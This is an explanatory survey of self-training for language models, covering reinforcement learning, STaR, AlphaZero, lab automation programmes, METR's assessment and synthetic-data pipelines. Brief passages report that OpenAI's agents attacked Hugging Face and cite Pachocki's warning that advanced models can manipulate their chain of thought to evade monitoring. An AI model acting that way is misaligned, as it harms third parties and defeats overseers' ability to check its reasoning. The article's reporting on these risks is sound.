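# Self-training as a design goal for large language models: synthetic data, self-play and sandboxed self-modification

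## What it means for a language model to train itself

Self-training means training a language model on material that it or an earlier version of it produced. The material may be text, problems with worked solutions, or records of the model using software tools. The wider term self-improvement also covers changes to the program code around a model. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, use that term only when the process runs without continuing human annotation or correction and each round builds on the output of the previous one. A second model may still grade the answers, or an ordinary program may test them.

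### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An ordinary program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training changes the weights, which normally stay fixed when the finished model is used.

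Most companies don't publish their training methods. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence. The first stage is pretraining, in which the network processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens, much of it text from the web along with academic papers. A training program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Two shorter stages follow, one with a lot of mathematics and code, the other with many long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little training in answering requests.

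Fine-tuning uses much the same method as pretraining, but the text now consists of requests paired with good responses. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it answers, the training data includes long passages of reasoning that models wrote. A further stage uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

The last kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives the model no responses to copy. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a verifier checks whether each is right, for instance by comparing the final number with a reference answer or by running code against tests. Training then raises the probability of the attempts that passed. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports measurements of this stage for Olmo 3. One group of processors only wrote attempts,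 which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. For the larger reasoning model, this writing used 87% of the energy spent on its own post-training. The processors that updated the weights sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for attempts. The Olmo 3 team also removed problems with too high a pass rate (the share of attempts that the verifier accepts), since a problem that the model always solves provides no failed attempts to compare with the successful ones.

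Reinforcement learning is therefore already a limited form of self-training, because the model learns from its own attempts. But people wrote most of the pretraining text, and they still collect the problems and the answers or tests that go with them, write the training code, and decide what the model should be good at. They also have to work out how to train it, which can take most of the computing time. Morrison and colleagues found that, excluding data generation, 82% of the computing time behind Olmo 3 went to trial runs, failed runs and comparisons between recipes, and the rest to the runs that produced the released models.

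A finished model only turns text into text. To make it act, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and carries out the actions it requests. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, include standing instructions, tool definitions, stored notes and stopping rules in the scaffold. The model and scaffold together make up an agent. Nobody can work out a model's habits by reading its billions of weights, but the scaffold is text and code that a person or the agent itself can open and edit.

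### The loop and what it changes

In a self-training loop, the model does some of the training work that people would otherwise do. The steps are propose, attempt, verify, keep and update. For example, a model proposes a programming exercise, along with tests that a correct solution would pass. A copy of the same model attempts the exercise, perhaps sixteen times, and a verifier runs every attempt against the tests. A filter keeps only the attempts that passed, and may also drop exercises that were too easy or too hard. An update then incorporates what was kept into the system, and the next round starts from the updated system.

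People can do any of these steps instead of the model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people propose the changes and can inspect each update before it goes any further. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, partly by who validates a change. Nearly all of the papers describe loops in which an automatic signal selects the changes and people audit the results.

Self-training depends mostly on the verifying step. The loop improves whatever its verifier rewards, so "better" can only mean better by that verifier's standard. Chen and colleagues trace the failures of such loops to this dependence. They find that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they cannot.

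The update can change the training data, the weights or the surrounding code. Suppose a coding agent often hands in its work without running the tests. The loop could write a few thousand records in which the agent does run them, though the agent's behaviour will not change until someone trains on those records. It could change the weights, by fine-tuning on the records or by reinforcement learning that rewards only tested work. Or it could change the code, by adding a line to the agent's instructions or a check in the scaffold that blocks untested submissions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes weight updates as slower but more stable, with gains that spread across tasks, and scaffold updates as faster and easier to reverse. Deleting the added line restores the old scaffold exactly, while cleanly undoing a weight update requires a saved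 copy of the old weights. The surrounding code also includes the training program, and a change there alters every later update.

A model that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake will start the next task exactly as it started this one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts an improvement as lasting only if it carries over to later tasks.

### Why laboratories want it

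Public human-written text for training language models is running short. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens and expected models to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Olmo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion weights, was trained on about 2% of that amount. The forecast dates from June 2024 and excludes private records and synthetic data, which models write.

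Pretraining text was also cheap, because people had written it for other purposes. Worked solutions to hard problems cost more. Yang and colleagues point out that expert annotation is expensive, that experts have limited time, and that each addition costs more as a data set grows. As a model improves, fewer people can write examples it would learn from.

The most ambitious reason for self-training is to exceed human examples. Yang and colleagues argue that once a model matches the people who grade it, their grades may carry too little information to guide further improvement. A self-training loop offers a way past this limit because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, a computer can confirm a proof that none of the people running it could have written. Because the argument depends on such a check, it is strong for mathematics and programming but much weaker for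 historical judgement or medical advice, where recognising an answer better than any expert's may require more expertise than anyone has.

### Self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

Some researchers hope for a model that gets better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, a British statistician who proposed in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers gave the idea stricter forms, including the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help.

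If an agent revises its own instructions and as a result fixes 50 out of 100 bugs instead of 40, it has improved itself, but it may be no better at revising. To show that it is better at revising, the new agent would have to gain more from the next revision than the old agent would have gained from the same starting point with the same effort. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses nearly the same criterion for what it calls a "recursive gain", in which the successor that a system helped to build needs less work for the next step of similar size, or gets further with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement then requires consecutive gains of this kind across a series of systems.

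Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where k counts the rounds, X is the thing under revision, Φ is the feedback, and I is the improver, the whole procedure that proposes, tests and applies changes. In plain self-improvement X changes and I stays as people wrote it. In the recursive kind I changes too, later rounds run on the changed version, and that version produces larger gains than its predecessor would have.

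A coding agent's skill at coding is easy to confuse with its skill at self-modification, because revising a scaffold is itself a coding task. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that one such system's recursive improvement depends on how closely the two skills coincide. They can differ, and Liu and colleagues cite work on a system named HGM in which an agent's current score diverged from how productive its descendants were.

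A fair test starts the original and revised improvers from the same system and gives them equal budgets. Liu and colleagues report two such comparisons. In MetaRSI-v1, the revised improver added 7.2 points in the next stretch of work and the original added 4.9. Over five stretches, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. Those budgets exclude the resources used to revise the improver, and the gains shrank from stretch to stretch on both paths. In AIDE², three runs on each side ended at roughly 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which improver was better. These results suggest that an improver can get better in at least one setting, but the shrinking gains are far from the intelligence explosion Good described.

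*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursion as a process that can run through a whole research system of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Recursion therefore doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Machine-learning researchers trained models on the models' own output well before chatbots. In pseudo-labelling, for example, a team might have a few hundred labelled photographs and a million unlabelled ones. They train a classifier on the labelled photographs and run it on the rest. The team then adds the classifier's most confident guesses to the training set as true labels and trains again. Nobody checks those guesses, so confident mistakes also enter the training data as true labels. Huang and colleagues applied a similar approach to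 language models in 2022. According to *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), they improved a model's reasoning without supervised data by using self-consistency, which means sampling several lines of reasoning for each question and taking the most frequent answer as correct.

Board games offered a much better way to judge results. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a DeepMind Go program that, unlike its predecessors, studied no human games. It began with random moves and played only against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

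Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. For any position the network outputs a set of move probabilities, p, and an expected result, v. A search program uses both to look ahead and arrives at revised probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules score it: z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

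l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one. The second pulls the network's immediate choice of moves towards the choice the search reached, and the third keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. The next search starts from a stronger network, so the next games are better training data. Here too, most of the hardware produced training data, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games and 64 training the networks. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training.

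AlphaGo Zero used an acceptance test: a new network started generating the self-play games only after it had won more than 55% of its games against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped the test and updated one network continuously, but the rules still determined the result of every game. The skill did not transfer between games, however. *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that a chess network cannot play Go well.

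Go had a perfect verifier because its rules determine who has won any finished game. No comparable rules determine whether a legal argument, a diagnosis or an essay is right. Hassabis, whose company is exploring models that keep learning after release, makes the same contrast in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), calling the real world "way messier, way more complicated than the game".

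*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) got round the difficulty by using answers supplied by people. The researchers gave GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, a few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each question. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, then used the improved model to generate reasoning for the next round. They restarted each round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

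The loop eventually stalled, because questions the model never answered correctly contributed nothing to training. To fix this, the researchers revealed the right answer, had the model write reasoning that led to it, and deleted the hint from the training record, as if the model had worked the answer out unaided. This often improved the results and sped up learning on arithmetic. But the filter checked only the final answers. CommonsenseQA offers five options per question, so a blind guess passes one time in five, and whatever reasoning came before it goes into the training set.

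## What the labs propose and what people still decide

No AI company has shown a model that trains itself from start to finish. In STaR, people still supplied the questions, the answers and the training program. Companies now want to hand much more of the work to models. OpenAI and Anthropic began with their own researchers' daily work, and their agents already write code, run experiments and find faults in training jobs. Two startups, Recursive Superintelligence and Ineffable Intelligence, have raised large sums to build systems that improve themselves or learn from their own experience.

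### Four programmes

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called researchers' use of AI to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", as Fortune (2025) reported. That autumn, the company announced that it aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met this goal by its own measurements. Such an intern can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes this to mean a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. For now, people at OpenAI choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and they make the final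 decisions on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system.

Anthropic has not set a date for a model that designs its own successor. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company writes "We are not there yet" and says the outcome is not inevitable. It divides its work into engineering and research. In engineering, people give its model Claude a goal and no longer have to supply the method. In research, Claude can run a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person, but it is much weaker at choosing what to aim for. People still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

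Recursive Superintelligence intends its systems to analyse their own performance and improve themselves without human intervention, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise*. It plans to do this with open-ended algorithms, which keep producing new problems and solutions instead of stopping at a fixed target. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, runs the company, and his co-founders include Tim Rocktäschel, a professor at University College London who used to work at Google DeepMind. With fewer than 30 staff, the company raised more than $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Google's venture capital arm and the investment firm Greycroft led the round, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part. The founders plan to automate AI research first and other sciences later. They presented no results at launch, and the company's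 later benchmark results concern systems that rewrite code.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn "beyond the limits of human-generated data", in the words of Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that invested in it. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, calls this the largest seed investment ever in Europe. In its most extreme form, Silver's aim would be full self-training, where a system learns everything from its own experience, without text or examples from people, as AlphaZero did with board games. The fund's wording could also describe a system that starts from human text and then moves past it.

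Even in the limiting case, people would still have a large role. Ineffable relies on reinforcement learning, and as Kahn notes, the person training the model sets the reward. AlphaZero's reward came from the rules of the game, but for a system meant to make scientific discoveries, someone has to design a reward that distinguishes real discoveries from false ones.

| Company and its leader | What it plans to automate | What it has shown | What people still decide |
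|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Sam Altman) | Research tasks of a few days now, and an AI researcher's work by March 2028 | Agents that complete such tasks, often with human help on the way | Research priorities, which results to pursue, whether to scale, pause or release |
| Anthropic (Dario Amodei) | A growing share of engineering and experiments, with no date for full automation | Claude writing most of the company's code and running one open-ended project towards a goal that people set | Which problems matter, which results to trust, when to give up on an approach |
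| Recursive Superintelligence (Richard Socher) | AI research, then other sciences | No results at launch, some benchmark results since | The field to start with; the launch plan did not divide the work further |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Learning from experience in place of human data | Its founder's earlier game-playing systems; its backers cite no results from the company itself | The reward |

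### The companies' own figures

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done, which is useful but is little indication of how much faster the next model will arrive. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

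Staff estimates are weaker evidence. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, and cites research by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) judged that a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report, provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the granularity of its questions.

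Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude graded those sessions and counted one as a success when the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A grader that shares the agent's blind spots could miss the agent's mistakes.

A program can check some work more strictly. Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude changes the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The result shows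 how quickly models have improved at experiments with a fixed goal and a number to increase. Anthropic warns against concluding that it can train its large models 52 times as fast. The gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left.

METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), had people do a similar task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This doesn't conflict with the 52-fold figure, which measures a program's running time rather than researchers' time. But how fast a laboratory can work depends on the saving in people's time, which is much smaller.

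In the most ambitious of Anthropic's experiments, Claude agents ran a whole research project. People gave them an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The score was the share of a gap that the agents managed to close,

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, recovering a quarter of the gap would mean reaching 65. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

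Two people working forty-hour weeks would have put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it releases, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. This is a strong demonstration of automated research, but people had already done a large part of the research by turning a vague worry about supervision into something measurable.

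OpenAI's best-known figure is that, by mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so eight hours spent on a dead end count as a full workday. The figure therefore doesn't measure research output, although Kahn describes it as three days of output for each human day. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

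OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though the company had much more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. Agents' success rates, as estimated by an AI classifier, generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. Even so, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, which works under direction.

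### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these figures come from companies with an interest in how fast they appear to be moving. The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent about eleven weeks on it. They interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though companies give it free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

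METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

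The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump, at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. Once he adds unreleased internal models, he no longer finds that explanation plausible.

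METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this estimate very uncertain. If that figure is right, Anthropic without AI's help would now be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers at Anthropic did describe "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. A company can therefore double its pace with AI while people still direct the work that matters most to the next model.

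Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR discloses that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. Readers can see the benchmark trend but have to trust METR on why AI explains most of it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. However, METR has shown some willingness to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

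Many of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the findings may not carry over to more complex real work. Self-training also works best on tasks with clear answers. If Anthropic's loops are good at producing progress on such tasks, the index will record that progress fully but may barely reflect slower progress elsewhere.

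### What a doubled pace implies

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and writes in a personal capacity.

She treats a model's capability as the product of two things, the computing power used to train it and the "compute multipliers", or better methods that get more out of the same computing power. Their growth rates add up:

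growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth from better methods

Suppose training compute and better methods each used to supply half of the total. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply three times as much as before for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments are about equally important, and uses a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which

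rate of discovery ∝ √(L × K)

with L for labour and K for computing. If K doesn't speed up, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much L, and tripling it takes nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner at a faster pace, so keeping it up takes still more labour. Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold. She means that each researcher would have to work as if ten days passed for every day outside, which is worth more than a team ten times as large. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from internal models, close to her result.

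The agreement is weak evidence, because Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain and it depends heavily on the equal weights she gives labour and computing. Tripling the rate of discovery would take 27 times as much labour if labour counted for a third and computing for two-thirds, but about five times as much if those weights were reversed. The self-reports are also the kind of evidence that METR had found weak in May. Cotra's argument still explains how a company could report very large gains for individual researchers while its models improve only twice as fast.

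### Choosing the goals and checking the results

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a disagreement among observers about what these gains mean. Some see the start of the feedback loop that I. J. Good imagined, while others see ordinary tools used in work that people still direct. The companies' figures so far are consistent with both views. Most of the disagreement is about whether the work that still needs people will slow down the rest.

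Anthropic argues that Claude's weakness at choosing good problems may not hold progress back for long. It says that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude now does this work well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work than before.

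The objection comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic itself cites. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do 90% of the work 50 times as fast, the work as a whole gets done about 8.5 times as fast. However fast the agents become, the overall speedup can't exceed 10 times, because people still do the other 10% at their old speed. Anthropic has already met a version of this problem, when there was so much new code that human review became a bottleneck. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time.

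To get past that limit, models would have to take over some of the judgement too. Anthropic tested this on 129 real research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the person's choice. This judge rated the model's answer better in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview by April 2026. The sample favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. On another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude is getting better at finding alternatives to a poor choice, but in April it was still far from able to replace an experienced researcher's judgement.

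OpenAI's records support this. The company sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Plans take far fewer words than programs, so this fraction probably understates how much agents influence decisions. But people also corrected the agents often, and these corrections would be easy to miss in a count of agent-workdays.

People also have to check the results, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks this is becoming harder. In a September 2026 essay titled "An Alien Mind", reported by Kahn, he describes modern AI as "grown more than designed" and warns against assuming that it follows human principles. One of OpenAI's main ways of checking a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working on a task. Pachocki says this method is losing its value because advanced models can manipulate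 what they write and can sometimes finish complex tasks without writing any reasoning. He expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how far people can trust their monitoring.

Pachocki's strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to build defences. Kahn finds this circular, because the proposed defence against powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument could still hold if the defensive work came first and people could check it, but Pachocki says that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and he wants outside auditors and governments to enforce the companies' safety frameworks. He thinks the hard part of automating AI research is keeping people involved in the improvements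 that follow.

OpenAI has already slowed some of its own work. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems. In the following week, computing for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved much of their work to other models. OpenAI found that the increase on other models offset about 85% of the drop, so total computing in the reinforcement learning work it analysed barely changed.

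## Producing synthetic training data in bulk

Models already do much of the work of writing training data. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) cites technical reports from five model developers, all showing that synthetic data is central to training agents by reinforcement learning. None of the developers released the data or described in detail how they made it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) that it kept its established post-training methods and put almost all its effort into synthetic tasks and environments, which it credits with "essentially all of the observed gains". DeepSeek introduced no new algorithms in that release, so its view that data work now yields more than algorithmic work is a judgement rather than the result of a comparison.

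### The production line

A model first generates new data from seed material. The developer then checks the output, removes duplicates, mixes the rest with human data, trains a model on the mixture and measures the result.

Seeds make synthetic data more varied. A model asked for a million exercises with no other guidance tends to write many near-copies, whereas a million different web pages push it towards different subjects. Developers can choose seeds for their quality or their novelty, and *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), from the data company DatologyAI, compares the two. The researchers started with 10 billion tokens of high-quality web text and added 10 billion tokens of rephrased text. Small models trained on the mixture averaged 49.2% on 14 benchmarks when the added text rephrased the same pages, and 48.6% when it rephrased new pages of lower quality. Adding the lower-quality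 pages without rephrasing gave 45.6%. Rephrasing those pages therefore raised the average by 3 points, while the choice of seeds changed it by 0.6 points.

Models can also choose the seeds. Craw4LLM, a web crawler by Yang and colleagues, chooses which pages to visit by estimating how useful they will be for pretraining. It reached more than 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while visiting 21% of the pages.

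A small model is usually enough for rephrasing. In *BeyondWeb*'s tests, models trained on text from rephrasers with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights scored 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, also found that an 8-billion-weight model wrote better data than a 3-billion-weight one, but a 70-billion-weight model did no better than the 8-billion one and did worse for one style of text. This is probably because the source page supplies the facts and the model only has to restate them, whereas a model that writes hard problems has to supply much more itself.

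A program or a judge model can then check the output, but pretraining text often gets neither check because there is so much of it. Kang's team, for example, applied only light automatic filters.

Standard tools for removing duplicates look for documents that share many phrases. They can miss texts that give the same information in different words, such as a page and a model's rephrasing of it. DeepSeek calls some model-written text "implicit duplication". For V4.1-Flash, it removed the output of weaker models and poor machine translations from the pretraining text, because such material mostly restates existing information and may do harm over a long training run. *BeyondWeb* notes that researchers still lack a good measure of this kind of repetition. A developer who rephrases pages on purpose is therefore betting that the more useful format outweighs the repetition.

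Rephrased pages and textbooks usually go into pretraining alongside human text, while problems and tool-use tasks go into fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. To measure the effect, researchers train models of the same size on the same number of tokens from different mixtures and compare them on a held-out test.

In another *BeyondWeb* experiment, the researchers replaced half of a 20-billion-token collection with continuations written by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A model trained on the result scored 46.2%, the same as one trained on the full human collection, while training on the remaining half twice gave 45.5%. This comparison may overstate how well synthetic text can replace human text, because Llama had learned from far more than 20 billion tokens and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have brought in knowledge from outside the experiment. A model that continues its own training text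 has no such outside knowledge to add.

### Rephrased web text

DatologyAI's full recipe starts with a high-quality selection from DCLM, a public collection of web text. Models turn some pages into questions and answers, rewrite others in a teacher's style, and restructure others to fit more information into fewer words. The training mixture is 40% synthetic text and 60% ordinary web text from RedPajama, a lightly filtered public collection. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 180 billion tokens, that is 72 billion synthetic tokens.

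This model averaged 63.7% on the 14 benchmarks, against 56.6% for one trained only on RedPajama. It matched the RedPajama model's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, which makes training 7.7 times as fast, excluding the computing needed to rephrase the pages. The recipe also started from better pages than the baseline, so rephrasing does not explain the whole gain. The strongest rival was Nemotron-Synth, Nvidia's collection of 1.5 trillion rephrased tokens, which reached 61.1%. It also starts from high-quality pages, so DatologyAI's lead over it is a better measure of what the recipe adds. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in these comparisons.

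Matching the conversational style in which people mostly use chatbots accounts for only a small part of the benefit of rephrasing. The researchers estimate that less than 3% of web text is conversational, so they tested the effect of style by training models on more of the human conversations already on the web. Raising the share of conversations from 3.67% to 20% lifted the average score from 43.2% to 44.0%, and raising it to 50% added only another 0.1 points.

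Variety seems to matter more in long training runs. When the researchers rephrased everything as questions and answers, the advantage over plain web text appeared early and then levelled off, but with mixed formats it kept growing, even for a small model trained on a trillion tokens.

### Newly written textbook-style text

A model can also write training data from its own knowledge, given only a topic. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known. The best-documented open example is Cosmopedia, for which Mixtral-8x7B wrote more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories on a planned set of topics. The current version contains about 27 billion tokens.

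A textbook explains a subject in order and wastes few words, and a developer can have a model write one on any topic that the web covers badly. But the facts come from the model's weights, so its mistakes and gaps go into the training data, and there is no source page to check them against.

In DatologyAI's comparison, an 8-billion-weight model trained partly on Cosmopedia scored 58.6%, two points above a model trained on plain web text but well below the one that used the best rephrased data. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Cosmopedia because the dataset was too small. The researchers had to repeat it two to three times to fill 40% of 180 billion tokens, and about fifteen times for their trillion-token run.

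In a simpler experiment, the researchers prompted an 8-billion-weight model only to summarize each web page. A model trained on these summaries scored within half a point of one trained on Cosmopedia. Much of the benefit of textbook-style text may therefore come from its denser information, which simple summaries provide nearly as well.

### How much synthetic text to mix in

In the most systematic test of mixing human and synthetic text, Kang's team trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion weights and up to 200 billion tokens, using over 100,000 hours of processor time. They used Mistral-7B to generate three kinds of synthetic text: web pages in clear, encyclopedic English; web pages as questions and answers; and textbook chapters of about 450 tokens each. The human text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and was not filtered for quality.

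For each kind, the researchers trained models on mixtures with 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% synthetic text. They then measured the loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token, on held-out human text. To estimate what would happen with more data, they fitted the curve

L(D) = B/Dᵝ + E

where D is the number of training tokens, B and β describe how quickly more data helps, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. They fitted the curve to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and it predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%.

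Models trained only on rephrased pages did no better than models trained on web text, and models trained only on synthetic textbooks did clearly worse. With one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text, models reached the same loss as web-only models five to ten times as fast at the larger data budgets. A mixture with one-third textbooks gave better results than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbooks remained worse.

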